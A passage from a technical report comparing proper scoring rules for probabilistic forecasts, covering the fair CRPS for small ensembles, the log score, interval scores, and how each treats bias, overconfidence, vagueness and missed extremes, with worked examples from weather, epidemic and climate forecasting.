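Epidemic forecasters still use the WIS widely. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the same 11 intervals and weights, and *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in its field. However, *EpiFlow*'s formula applies the weight α_k/2 to the width but not to the penalties. Anyone who copied it would penalize each unit outside a 98% interval by 100 points instead of 1. Bracher and colleagues give a safer version.

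### Scoring a small ensemble

Many AI weather models issue an ensemble of simulated outcomes, so the evaluator has to estimate the CRPS from a limited number of members, x₁ to x_M. The distance form suggests an estimate:

CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

For an ensemble with members at 8, 10 and 12 °C and an outcome of 13 °C, the average distance to the outcome is (5 + 3 + 1)/3 = 3. The double sum over all nine pairs of members is 16, so the second term is 16/18 = 0.89 and the CRPS is 3 − 0.89 = 2.11 °C.

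This estimate is biased because three of the nine pairs match a member with itself. The distance in those pairs is always zero, so the average distance is smaller than it would be between independent draws. On average, the score is too high by ½ E|X − X′| divided by M, which is 1.13/M for the temperature forecast. If one system samples 10 members from that forecast and another samples 50, their scores for an outcome of 13 °C average 2.10 and 2.01, although both systems have the same predictive distribution.

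The bias also favours ensembles that are too narrow. Suppose the truth is normal with standard deviation σ, and a system draws its M members from a normal distribution with the right mean. The expected score is lowest when that distribution has a standard deviation of σc/√(2 − c²), where c = (M − 1)/M. This is 96% of the correct spread for 50 members, 83% for 10 and 38% for 2.

The remedy is to leave out the self-pairs and divide by the number of genuine ones:

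fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_i − y| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σ Σ |x_i − x_j|.

For the three members above, the second term becomes 16/12 = 1.33 and the score 1.67. A single small ensemble can still score far from the exact 1.99, but the average over many such ensembles is correct. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, credits this adjustment to Ferro et al. (2008). The adjustment is now routine for AI weather models. *Sonny-ENS* (2026), for example, forecasts with 51 members but runs some checks with 18, and uses the fair CRPS so that scores from the two ensemble sizes are comparable.

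The correction matters most in training, where ensembles are small because each extra member takes computing time. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained an ECMWF weather model on a version of the CRPS, with four members at low resolution and two at high resolution. With so few members, training on the ordinary estimate would have made the model's forecasts far too confident.

However, if all members except one equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without changing the fair CRPS. With two members at 13 and 1,000 °C and an outcome of 13 °C, the average distance to the outcome is 493.5 and the second term is also 493.5, so the fair CRPS is zero, as it would be for a perfect forecast. Lang and colleagues warn that this is more likely with the low-precision arithmetic common in training, so they use an "almost fair" CRPS, which is 95% fair CRPS and 5% ordinary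 CRPS. In the example, the ordinary CRPS is 246.75, so the mixture gives 12.3, and training can lower the score by moving the stray member toward the outcome.

The fair CRPS also assumes that the members are independent draws. Roberts shows how this can fail, using a made-up ensemble that starts out perfectly reliable. A calibration step stretches or shrinks the members around their common mean by the amount that minimizes the fair CRPS. Every adjusted member then depends on the same mean, so the members are no longer independent, and the step improves the score while making the forecast worse. If the predictable part of the outcome, the members' noise and the outcome's own noise have equal variances, Roberts's formulas imply that the step widens a 10-member ensemble by 23% and more than doubles the spread of a 3-member one.

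Roberts found the same problem in a neural network that corrects all ensemble members together and lets information pass between them. A network that corrects each member separately did not have this problem. It stayed reliable whether it trained on three members or nine, and whether it then ran on nine or 100.

Some systems issue a list of quantiles, which looks just like an ensemble. Zamo and Naveau (2018) found in simulations that the most accurate way to estimate the CRPS depends on which of the two the evaluator has. For example, if the evaluator treats the ten quantiles of the temperature forecast from the previous section as ensemble members, the ordinary formula gives 3.93 and the fair formula gives 3.81, while the exact value is 3.88. The ordinary formula is slightly closer here because evenly spaced quantiles are not random draws and need no correction for chance.

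### The log score

The log score is the simplest to write down:

LS(f, y) = −ln f(y),

where f is the forecast density. The density of the temperature forecast is 0.065 at 13 °C, 0.0088 at 15 °C and 0.00000074 at 20 °C, so the scores are 2.74, 4.74 and 14.11. If one forecaster's score is lower than another's by d, her density at the outcome was e^d times as high.

For a normal forecast,

LS = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²),

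which for the temperature forecast is 1.61 + (y − 10)²/8. The penalty for a miss grows with its square. When the miss doubles from 5 to 10 degrees, the penalty quadruples, from 3.13 to 12.5. The CRPS only goes from 3.88 to 8.87, and the interval score rises by a steady 20 points per degree. This quadratic growth comes from the shape of the bell curve. With a forecast whose density falls off more slowly, such as the Laplace distribution, the log score also grows linearly.

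Only differences between forecasters' log scores are meaningful, because a single score depends on the units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit adds ln 1.8 = 0.59 to everyone's score. The score is also negative whenever the density is above 1.

The log score is infinite if the forecast density at the outcome is zero. If a system spreads its probability evenly between 4 and 16 °C, its log score is 2.48 at both 13 and 15 °C but infinite at 20 °C. Its average log score is then also infinite over any set of days that includes a 20 °C outcome. Its CRPS at 20 °C is 8.0, slightly better than the normal forecast's 8.87.

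The organisers of the FluSight flu challenge dealt with this by capping the loss at 10. Bracher and colleagues note that the capped score is no longer proper. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a probability below e^−10, about 1 in 22,000, loses 10 points if it happens, whether she reports that probability or zero. She does better to report zero and move the probability to other outcomes.

Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight also used a "multibin" log score, which added up the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome and its neighbouring categories. This score is also improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks that three adjacent categories are equally likely, and that the score counts one neighbour on each side. If she reports this honestly, her expected loss is 0.27, but if she puts all her probability on the middle category, her loss is zero whichever of the three occurs.

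Some quantities have no density. The chance of exactly 0 mm of rain tomorrow may be 60%, and no density curve can represent a positive probability at a single value. Rounded outcomes, such as temperatures in whole degrees, cause a related problem, because a forecaster can replace her smooth density with narrow spikes at the whole numbers. If each spike is a thousandth of a degree wide, the density there is 1,000 times as high, and her score improves by ln 1,000 = 6.9 although she knows nothing new. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting competition. The evaluator can avoid it by scoring the probability of each recorded value, or by using a score based on the CDF, such as the CRPS.

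### When a system supplies only quantiles or samples

An evaluator can compute the CRPS for almost any forecast format, including a CDF, a set of quantiles or an ensemble. The log score needs a density, which neither an ensemble nor a list of quantiles provides. According to *Ensemble forecasts* in the documentation of the scoringrules software library, ensembles therefore generally need extra assumptions about the shape of the distribution before anyone can compute a log score.

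One option is to divide the scale into bins and score the probability of the bin that contains the outcome. With bins one degree wide, the temperature forecast gives the bin around 13 °C a probability of 0.066, and the score is 2.72, close to the exact 2.74. With a bin from 12 to 16 °C, outcomes of 13 and 15 °C both score 1.85, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. All forecasters must use the same bins, because wider bins contain more probability. Bracher and colleagues add that it is hard to agree on bins in a new epidemic, when the numbers vary greatly between places and from week to week.

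The evaluator can interpolate between quantiles. The range from the 0.9-quantile (12.56 °C) to the 0.95-quantile (13.29 °C) contains 5% of the probability, so its average density is 0.069. This gives a score of 2.68 for 13 °C, which is again close.

The evaluator cannot interpolate beyond the outermost quantile. The Hub's highest quantile is the 0.99-quantile, here 14.65 °C, and the forecast doesn't specify how the last 1% of probability is spread above it. If the evaluator assumes that the density decays exponentially, an outcome of 20 °C scores 10.0 with an average excess of one degree and 8.0 with an average excess of two degrees. With the original normal distribution, it scored 14.1. So the evaluator rather than the forecaster determines the score in the cases that weigh most in the average. Bracher and colleagues calculate that with more than 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly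 calibrated model would have about one such case a week, so they decided against approximating the log score for the Hub's forecasts.

The log score of a sample also depends on how the sample is turned into a density. A common method is to centre a bell curve on each member and average the curves. With members at 8, 10 and 12 °C and an outcome of 20 °C, the log score is 34.0 if each curve has a standard deviation of 1 °C and 10.7 if it is 2 °C.

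Another method is to fit a single normal distribution to the ensemble. The resulting score depends on the number of members, as the CRPS does, and *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (2024) shows how to adjust for this. An evaluator can also use the Dawid–Sebastiani score, (y − μ)²/σ² + 2 ln σ, which depends only on the ensemble's mean μ and standard deviation σ. According to scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, it is proper for any forecast with a finite mean and variance.

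ScoringBench, which compares many kinds of model, converts every forecast to a histogram before it computes any score that needs a density. For models that output quantiles or samples, Landsgesell and colleagues first draw a smooth CDF through them, then divide the range into bins of equal width and treat the density as constant within each bin. Without this smoothing, two identical quantiles would imply a positive probability at a single value, where the density is infinite. The CRPS uses the original forecasts without smoothing. Density scores computed this way depend partly on the conversion, so a user who needs them should check whether a different number of bins changes the order of the models.

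### What a wrong forecast costs on average

Both scores also have a formula for the average price of being wrong. If the outcome follows a distribution G and the forecaster issues F, her expected loss is higher than that of someone who issues G by

- ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx under the CRPS, and
- ∫ g(x) ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx under the log score, where f and g are the densities.

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory. Krüger (2026) points out in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* that the CRPS version stays the same if F and G are swapped, while the log score and quantile score versions do not. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that the log score favours a normal forecast that is too wide over one that is too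 narrow by the same factor, while the CRPS does the opposite.

### Should only the outcome count?

The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the density at the value that occurred, and statisticians have argued for decades about this property. The CRPS depends on the whole distribution, including the probability of temperatures that did not occur.

Defenders of locality think this is how it should be. In 1979 José Bernardo wrote that, in judging a scientist's conclusions, one should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". He also proved that, under some technical conditions, the log score is the only proper local scoring rule, apart from changes of scale and terms that do not depend on the forecast. Siegert et al. (2019) cite a similar argument from 2010 by Benedetti, who named additivity, locality and strict properness as basic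 requirements for a score and showed that only the log score meets all three.

These proofs show what follows from locality, but they don't justify requiring it. Someone who doesn't accept that requirement can accept the proofs and still use the CRPS.

A more practical defence of the log score is that it makes forecasters take unlikely events seriously. Suppose two systems' forecasts differ only in the chance of a temperature above 20 °C, which is one in a thousand for the first and one in a million for the second. If the temperature does exceed 20 °C, and the densities at the outcome differ by the same factor, the second system's log score is worse by 6.9. Under the CRPS, the squared gap at thresholds between 20 °C and the outcome is 0.998 for the first system and 1.000 for the second, a difference of about 0.002 per degree. Bracher and colleagues, who prefer the WIS for the Hub, concede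 that the log score may be more appropriate if a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

Critics of the log score object that a score should give credit for being close. Suppose two systems forecast a temperature that turns out to be 15 °C. The first put 90% of its probability between 12 and 14 °C and 10% between 14 and 16 °C. The second put 90% between 0 and 2 °C and 10% between 14 and 16 °C. Both have a density of 0.05 at the outcome, so both get a log score of 3.00, although the first put all its probability within 3 °C of the outcome and the second put 90% at least 13 °C away. The CRPS is 1.4 for the first system and 11.1 for the second. Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have long preferred scores that are sensitive to distance, and consider this sensitivity particularly desirable when forecasts have several peaks, as in this example.

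The other objection is that the log score can depend on probabilities too small for anyone to check. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, F with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and G with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The actual count is 190, far above both means. F gets the better log score, 9.37 against 9.69, because it is wider and its upper tail is slightly heavier. These scores correspond to probabilities for the outcome of about 8.5 in 100,000 under F and 6.2 in 100,000 under G. Finding out which of these figures was better calibrated would take an enormous number of forecasts.

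G has a better WIS (87.8) than F (103.9) because G's quantiles are closer to 190. If the count is the number of hospital beds needed, a manager who prepared for the 0.95-quantile would have had 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both are far too few, but G would have left ten fewer patients without a bed.

The statistician Robert Winkler suggested in 1996 that local scores may suit questions of inference, such as which hypothesis the data support, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. The hospital example is one such decision, because each missing bed adds to the harm. The example is a weaker guide when the harm comes all at once, as when a river tops a wall, because being close then doesn't reduce the harm.

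The two kinds of score often rank the same forecasters highest. The same three models came out on top on every score that Bracher and colleagues applied to the 26 flu models. The log score and the WIS differed most on two models whose central forecasts were fairly accurate but whose tails were too thin. These two did well on the WIS and exceptionally badly on the log score.

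## How each score treats bias and overconfidence

A forecast can be biased, with its centre in the wrong place, or it can have the wrong spread, which makes it either overconfident or vague. To compare what these errors cost, suppose that an outcome follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Four forecasters issue normal distributions for it. The first is correct, the second is vague, the third is overconfident, and the fourth has the right spread but a mean that is half a standard deviation too high. Their expected losses are:

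| Forecaster | Mean | Standard deviation | CRPS | Log score | 90% interval score | 99% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 0.564 | 1.419 | 4.13 | 5.78 |
| Vague | 0 | 2 | 0.656 | 1.737 | 6.58 | 10.30 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 0.5 | 0.610 | 2.226 | 6.27 | 21.26 |
| Shifted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.634 | 1.544 | 4.66 | 6.59 |

The correct forecaster has the lowest loss in every column, as properness guarantees, but the order of the other three depends on the score. From best to worst, they rank overconfident, shifted, vague under the CRPS; shifted, vague, overconfident under the log score and the 99% interval score; and shifted, overconfident, vague under the 90% interval score.

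The scores also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The overconfident forecaster's CRPS is only 8% higher than the correct forecaster's, but her 99% interval score is almost four times as high.

The two interval scores rank the forecasters differently because the penalty for each unit by which an outcome misses the interval is 20 points for a 90% interval but 200 for a 99% interval. The overconfident forecaster's 90% interval runs from −0.82 to 0.82 and contains only 59% of outcomes, so she is penalized often. The vague forecaster's 90% interval contains 99.9% of outcomes, so her score comes almost entirely from its width.

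With 50% intervals, the overconfident forecaster scores 2.70 and the vague one 3.03. With 95% intervals, they score 8.88 and 7.84. In this example, choosing a 90% interval instead of a 95% one changes which forecaster wins.

### Too wide or too narrow by the same factor

The vague forecaster's standard deviation is twice the true one, and the overconfident forecaster's is half the true one. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS gives the narrower forecast in such a pair the better score for distributions of any shape.

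The proof starts from the previous section's formula for the average cost of issuing F when the truth is G, or the excess loss for short:

D(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

Let G_k be the true distribution stretched by a factor k, so that G_k(x) = G(x/k). Swapping the two distributions doesn't change a squared difference, so D(G_k, G) = D(G, G_k). Substituting x = kt then gives

D(G, G_k) = ∫ (G(x) − G(x/k))² dx = k ∫ (G(kt) − G(t))² dt = k · D(G_{1/k}, G).

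A forecast that is k times too wide therefore has exactly k times the excess loss of one that is k times too narrow. In the table, the excess is 0.0916 for the vague forecaster and 0.0458 for the overconfident one.

Stretching a plot of the overconfident forecaster's CDF and the true CDF horizontally to twice its width gives curves with standard deviations of 1 and 2. These are the vague forecaster's curves with forecast and truth swapped. The gaps between the curves are as tall as before but twice as wide. The CRPS is measured in the units of the quantity, so its penalty for the vague forecaster's error is twice its penalty for the overconfident forecaster's.

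The same argument works for some other proper scores. The quadratic score, ∫f(x)²dx − 2f(y), is a repaired version of the improper linear score and depends on the density f. Densities get lower when a distribution is stretched, so the factor k turns into 1/k and the wider forecast has the smaller excess loss. Buchweitz and colleagues also treat the spherical score, −f(y)/√(∫f(x)²dx), and the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Their results compare a forecast that is k times too wide with one that is k times too narrow:

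| Score | Which error costs more? |
|---|---|
| CRPS | Too wide, by a factor of k |
| Quadratic score | Too narrow, by a factor of k |
| Spherical score | Neither |
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | Too narrow |
| Log score | Too narrow for most familiar distributions, with exceptions |

If the quantity is always positive, an evaluator can remove the asymmetry from the CRPS by giving each threshold x the weight 1/x. This is the same as computing the CRPS on the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. But these weights introduce a new asymmetry, because a forecast shifted up now receives a smaller penalty than one shifted down by the same amount. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that no set of weights removes both asymmetries.

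### The log score and its exceptions

For normal distributions, the excess log score has a simple formula:

- ln k + 1/(2k²) − ½ for a forecast that is k times too wide, and
- −ln k + k²/2 − ½ for a forecast that is k times too narrow.

At k = 2 the penalty is 0.32 for vagueness and 0.81 for overconfidence, and at k = 10 the penalties are 1.8 and 47.2. The penalty for vagueness grows with the logarithm of k, while the penalty for overconfidence grows with the square of k. Overconfidence has the larger penalty for every k above 1, because the difference between the two is zero at k = 1 and increases at a rate of (k² − 1)²/k³, which is positive for every k above 1.

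Buchweitz and colleagues extend this result to the exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions, which describe many waiting times, rainfall amounts and lifetimes. In their section on simulated data, they write that the log score favors forecasts that are too narrow for a symmetric Laplace distribution. That must be a slip, because it contradicts their theorem. For a Laplace distribution, doubling the scale worsens the expected log score by 0.19, and halving it worsens the score by 0.31.

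The result does not hold for every distribution. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. *A closed-form formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between Cauchy distributions* (Chyzak and Nielsen, 2019) shows that the excess log score between two Cauchy distributions is always finite and stays the same if forecast and truth are swapped. *On the Kullback-Leibler divergence between location-scale densities* (2019) shows that when the two distributions share a centre, this excess depends only on the ratio of their scales. Doubling the scale therefore adds the same excess score as halving it, ln(9/8) or about 0.12. Because of the heavy tails, even a narrow Cauchy forecast leaves some density far from its centre, so surprises are penalised much less than under a normal forecast.

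For the inverse gamma distribution, the log score instead favours a scale that is too small. Suppose a delivery van's speed over a fixed route follows a gamma distribution. Its travel time, which is distance divided by speed, then follows an inverse gamma distribution. Converting forecasts from speed to time adds the same amount to every forecaster's log loss, so the differences between forecasters stay the same. For speed, the log score favours a scale that is too large, which corresponds to a travel-time scale that is too small.

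For counts, the log score can punish a wide forecast more than a narrow one, contrary to the usual rule. Suppose daily hospital admissions follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of 10. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 20 has an excess log score of 3.07, while one with a mean of 5 has an excess of 1.93. The lower forecast is also narrower, because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean.

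### Does the CRPS reward overconfidence?

The correct forecast always has the lowest expected CRPS, so these results do not mean that the CRPS rewards overconfidence. Whether it penalizes overconfidence less than vagueness depends on how one matches the two errors.

Standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 are equally far from the true value of 1 as ratios, but not as differences, since 2 is one unit too high and 0.5 is only half a unit too low. If the errors are matched as differences, the vaguer forecaster has a standard deviation of 1.5 and scores better, with an expected CRPS of 0.592 against the overconfident forecaster's 0.610.

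Neither way of matching is the right one in general. A more direct method is to ask how vague a forecaster can be before her expected loss is as high as that of a forecaster whose standard deviation is 0.5:

| Score | Standard deviation that ties with 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% interval score | 1.54 |
| CRPS | 1.66 |
| 90% interval score | 1.90 |
| 95% interval score | 2.27 |
| Log score | 3.55 |
| 99% interval score | 4.13 |

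A score that penalized doubling and halving the standard deviation equally would have a 2 in this table, and one that penalized equal differences in either direction equally would have a 1.5. The CRPS and the 50% and 90% interval scores fall between the two. Under the log score, a forecaster can overstate the standard deviation more than threefold and still beat one who understates it by half.

The CRPS is in the upper part of the table because it averages the quantile scores at all levels, and most levels are far from the tails. A forecast that is too narrow only slightly worsens the scores of the quantiles near the middle, which lie close to the centre anyway. It worsens the scores of the outer quantiles more, but these are only a small part of the average.

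The asymmetry is also small when the errors are small. If one forecast is too wide by a factor of 1.1 and another is too narrow by the same factor, the wider one's excess CRPS is 10% higher, and both excesses are tiny. You can usually ignore the asymmetry when comparing two well-tuned systems, but not when comparing a badly overconfident system with a badly vague one.

So far, this report has assumed that the forecast has the right centre. If a forecaster's mean is one standard deviation too high and she cannot correct it, she gets her best expected CRPS with a spread 1.47 times the true one, and her best expected log score with a spread 1.41 times as wide. Both scores therefore give her a reason to widen her forecasts, and a biased system that is also overconfident does badly under either.

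### Bias upwards and bias downwards

Suppose a forecast has exactly the right shape and spread but is shifted by a distance m. Under the CRPS, the excess loss is the same whether the shift is up or down, even if the distribution is skewed. This again follows from symmetry. If the forecast is too high by m, moving both it and the truth down by m leaves the gaps between their CDFs unchanged, so the excess loss stays the same. Swapping the two distributions doesn't change the excess loss either, and it gives a forecast that is too low by m. Buchweitz and colleagues show that the quadratic, spherical and Dawid–Sebastiani scores have the same property.

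The log score penalizes equal shifts in either direction equally only if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose that the wait for a repair crew follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour. One forecaster issues this distribution shifted half an hour later, and another issues it shifted half an hour earlier. Both have an expected CRPS of 0.607, compared with 0.5 for the correct forecast. But the first forecaster's expected log score is infinite, because she gives zero density to waits shorter than half an hour, and 39% of waits are that short. The second forecaster's expected log score is only 0.5 worse than the correct forecast's, even though she puts some probability on negative waits, which are impossible.

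Less extreme right-skewed distributions also tend to have a steep lower side and a long upper tail. Shifting the forecast up leaves many outcomes on the steep side, where the density falls quickly, so the log score tends to penalise upward shifts more. Buchweitz and colleagues report the opposite from simulations with a right-skewed Laplace distribution, but the density they give does not support this. With their skew parameter of 0.2, shifting the forecast up by one scale unit worsens the expected log score by 0.075, while shifting it down by the same amount worsens it by 0.062.

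People who act on forecasts often care about the direction of an error, and the quantile score takes this into account. For a standard normal outcome, a 0.9-quantile forecast that is half a unit too low has an excess loss of 0.027, compared with 0.018 for one that is half a unit too high. At one unit, the figures are 0.127 and 0.057. As errors grow, the ratio of the two losses approaches 9, the ratio of the penalty rates. Very small errors have about the same excess loss in either direction. A pharmacist who uses this score will therefore see a clear difference between systems that understate demand and systems that overstate it only if the errors are fairly large.

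Full distributions can have asymmetric scores too. Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020), in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, give the example of a policymaker who will have to stimulate the economy if employment growth falls below some level. She has more to fear from forecasts that are too optimistic. Their score works threshold by threshold, like the CRPS, with a parameter c between 0 and 1 that sets the asymmetry. At each threshold it

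1. takes the squared gap between the forecast probability and the right answer,
2. subtracts the squared gap that a forecast probability of c would have had, and
3. divides the result by (1 − c)² if the forecast probability is above c, and by c² if it is not.

Suppose c is 0.9 and the true probability that the quantity is at or below some threshold is also 0.9. A forecast probability of 0.95 then has an excess loss of 0.25, which is 81 times the excess of 0.003 for a forecast of 0.85. A forecast distribution that is too low puts too much probability below each threshold, so a c near 1 penalizes such forecasts more heavily than ones that are too high. The policymaker would choose a c near 0. The score is strictly proper for every c between 0 and 1.

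Iacopini and colleagues argue that such a score is needed because the CRPS and its weighted versions treat errors in both directions alike, but this is true only of the CRPS. Suppose an evaluator gives a weight of 1 to thresholds above 1 and ignores the rest. In the standard normal example, a forecast shifted up by 0.5 has an excess threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.0103, and one shifted down by 0.5 has an excess of 0.0028. The excess is almost four times as large for the forecast that is too high, which may surprise someone who weights high values out of fear of underestimating them. Among these scores, the quantile score at a high level is the simplest that penalizes forecasts for being too low.

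### Bias against the wrong spread

The relative price of bias and wrong spread also differs between the scores. Consider errors of a tenth of the true standard deviation:

| Error | Excess CRPS | Excess log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.1 | 0.0028 | 0.0050 |
| Standard deviation 1.1 | 0.0013 | 0.0085 |
| Standard deviation 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0119 |

The CRPS penalizes the bias about twice as much as the error in spread, while the log score penalizes the bias about half as much as the error in spread. So if one system has a slightly wrong mean and another has a slightly wrong spread, the two scores may well rank them differently.

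In *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) found the same tendency in climate simulations. They split the excess CRPS into a part due to a shift and a part due to a difference in spread by comparing the central intervals of the two distributions. They did the same for the area between the two CDFs, a simpler measure that does not square the gaps. For normal distributions, they proved that differences in spread make up a smaller share of the excess CRPS than of the area.

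They then applied both measures to 29 climate models, comparing the distributions of monthly maximum temperatures in European summers from 1979 to 2005 with observations in 136 grid cells. The models' distributions were consistently too wide, and most models were also biased in one direction across the continent. For some models, the excess spread accounted for a substantial part of the area between the CDFs, but its contribution to the excess CRPS was largely negligible, so CRPS ranks these models mostly by bias. That may be the wrong emphasis for heat planning, because the spread determines how often the temperature gets far above its average.

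The split also works for the CRPS of a single outcome. The spread part is the score the forecast would have received if the outcome had equalled the forecast's median, and the rest comes from the outcome being above or below that median. For a correct normal forecast, the spread part makes up 41% of the expected CRPS. In the table at the start of this section, it makes up 71% for the vague forecaster and 19% for the overconfident one. Reporting this share next to the CRPS shows which kind of error caused a high score.

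Scores also differ in how they weigh a small error that occurs everywhere against a large one that occurs rarely. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate this with five made-up models that each forecast a single number for every input between −3 and 3. Model A is always 0.1 too high. Model B is perfect except in a narrow range covering one fifteenth of the inputs, where it is 2 too high. Each model's score is the average of its absolute error raised to a power β, which gives absolute error at β = 1 and squared error at β = 2.

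At β = 0.2, model B ranks first of the five and model A second. At β = 2, model A ranks first and model B fourth. The two tie when 0.1^β = 2^β/15, at β ≈ 0.90. Absolute error (β = 1), which the CRPS reduces to for single-number forecasts, is just past that point and gives model A a loss of 0.10 and model B a loss of 0.13. Squared error (β = 2) widens the gap, with losses of 0.01 and 0.27. If the narrow range contains the inputs that matter, such as a river in flood, even squared error may understate how bad model B is.

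### Rankings of real forecasts

Buchweitz and colleagues tested whether the asymmetry between wide and narrow forecasts changes rankings in practice. Their main data were COVID-19 Forecast Hub predictions from ten forecasters that had done well in an earlier evaluation. These covered weekly deaths in each US state, one to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to March 2023. They ranked the forecasters on each task, divided each rank by the number taking part, and averaged the results. They also ranked the forecasts by variance in the same way to see which forecasters were usually the vaguest.

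The four vaguest forecasters ranked an average of 2 places higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the four sharpest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS than under the log score. None of the eight moved in the opposite direction. In a field of ten, these shifts are enough to change which models a health agency would consider the leaders. The pattern also fits what Bracher and colleagues found for the two flu models with thin tails.

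One weakness of the Hub result is that the researchers had to construct densities from the teams' quantiles. They interpolated between the quantiles and attached exponential tails beyond the outermost ones, so the log scores of the worst misses depend partly on those tails. They also discarded forecasts in which neighbouring quantiles were equal or in the wrong order. The direction of the shifts agrees with the theory, but the exact number of places could change with another construction.

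The second test used the M5 Uncertainty Competition, in which almost 900 teams forecast nine quantiles of retail sales for many products. The researchers converted the published forecasts of the 50 best teams to densities in the same way and ranked the teams under both scores. Teams with the vaguest forecasts again ranked higher under the log score than under the CRPS, and the reverse was true of teams with the sharpest forecasts.

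The 50 teams had already been selected by a weighted quantile loss, a close relative of the CRPS, so the data include few forecasters that such a score would rank badly. If the researchers also discarded forecasts with equal quantiles here, they would have lost many forecasts for slow-selling products, because the lower quantiles of those forecasts are often all zero.

The third test examined how the scores respond to a deliberate change in spread, rather than how they rank competitors. It used 30 climate models and observations of summer maximum temperatures from 1950 to 2014 at 3,055 grid points. At each point, the researchers shifted each model's distribution to match the observed mean, leaving only differences in spread and shape. If a distribution was too wide by some factor, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and vice versa.

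For all 30 models, turning wide forecasts into narrow ones lowered the average excess CRPS, and turning narrow forecasts into wide ones lowered the average excess log score. This shows that the asymmetry holds when the forecast and the truth have different shapes, as they do in any real application. The test doesn't measure how often the asymmetry changes which climate model scores best, because each model was compared only with an altered copy of itself.

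The data support the direction the theory predicts but give only one estimate of the effect's practical size, about two places in the Hub. If two systems swap places between the CRPS and the log score, a user should check their spreads first. If the system that does better on the log score has the wider spread, this asymmetry is a likely explanation. Comparing each system's coverage with its nominal level will show whether its spread is wrong.

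### Widening forecasts when conditions may shift

Buchweitz and colleagues also use the asymmetry to argue that a forecaster can gain by *hedging*, that is, by issuing something other than her best estimate in case that estimate is wrong. This seems to contradict properness, which is meant to make hedging pointless.

Suppose that a forecaster has so much past data that she knows the distribution exactly, and it is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Conditions are about to change, however, and next year's standard deviation will be either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. These are equal errors as ratios, which is how the paper sets up the problem. She can issue the old distribution, a normal distribution with a different spread, or the half-and-half mixture of the two possibilities. Her expected losses are:

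| Forecast | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal with the old standard deviation, 1 | 0.774 | 1.98 |
| Normal with the best standard deviation (1.15 for the CRPS, 1.46 for the log score) | 0.772 | 1.80 |
| Mixture of the two possibilities | 0.764 | 1.67 |

Under both scores she gains by widening the forecast, although the gain under the CRPS is tiny. The CRPS favours a wider forecast here, despite treating narrow forecasts more leniently, because the truth varies while the forecast stays fixed. If she keeps the old forecast, her excess CRPS will be 0.092 if next year's standard deviation is 2, and 0.046 if it is 0.5. The penalty is larger when the truth is wider, so she does best to widen her forecast. Under the log score the penalties are 0.81 and 0.32, and she widens it more.

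These results are consistent with properness, which guarantees that she cannot improve on the distribution she believes the outcome will follow. Once she thinks the standard deviation may change to 0.5 or 2, that distribution is the mixture, which has the lowest loss in both columns. The old distribution describes the past, so issuing it would no longer be honest. Widening the normal forecast helps only because it brings her closer to the mixture.

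The paper's result is still useful, because a forecaster often suspects a shift without knowing how likely each possibility is, and so has no mixture to issue. Buchweitz and colleagues show that she may still know which way to adjust her forecast if shifts up and down by the same factor are equally likely. For normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull distributions, the log score always gives her a reason to widen the forecast. For an exponential distribution, the CRPS also gives her a reason to widen it, but the quadratic score gives her a reason to narrow it, because its largest losses occur when the truth is narrower than expected.

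The assumption about factors matters as much here as it did in the comparison of vague and overconfident forecasters. If next year's standard deviation is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, which are equally far from the old value of 1, the best normal forecast under the log score is still wider than the old one, with a standard deviation of 1.12. Under the CRPS it is narrower, at 0.94. A developer who expects conditions to change therefore cannot rely on a general rule for adjusting a model trained with the CRPS. It is better to estimate how the spread might change and include that uncertainty in the forecast.

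## How each score treats missed extremes

A forecast can be right almost everywhere and still rule out the worst outcomes. Suppose that an outcome follows a standard normal distribution, whose 0.99-quantile is 2.33. One forecaster issues this distribution. Another issues the same distribution but moves the 1% of probability above 2.33 to the point 2.33 itself. According to this clipped forecast, a value above 2.33 is impossible, although one occurs in every 100 cases on average. The expected losses are:

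| Score | Correct forecaster | Clipped forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.56419 | 0.56421 |
| 90% interval score | 4.13 | 4.13 |
| 99% interval score | 5.78 | 5.90 |
| Log score | 1.419 | infinite |

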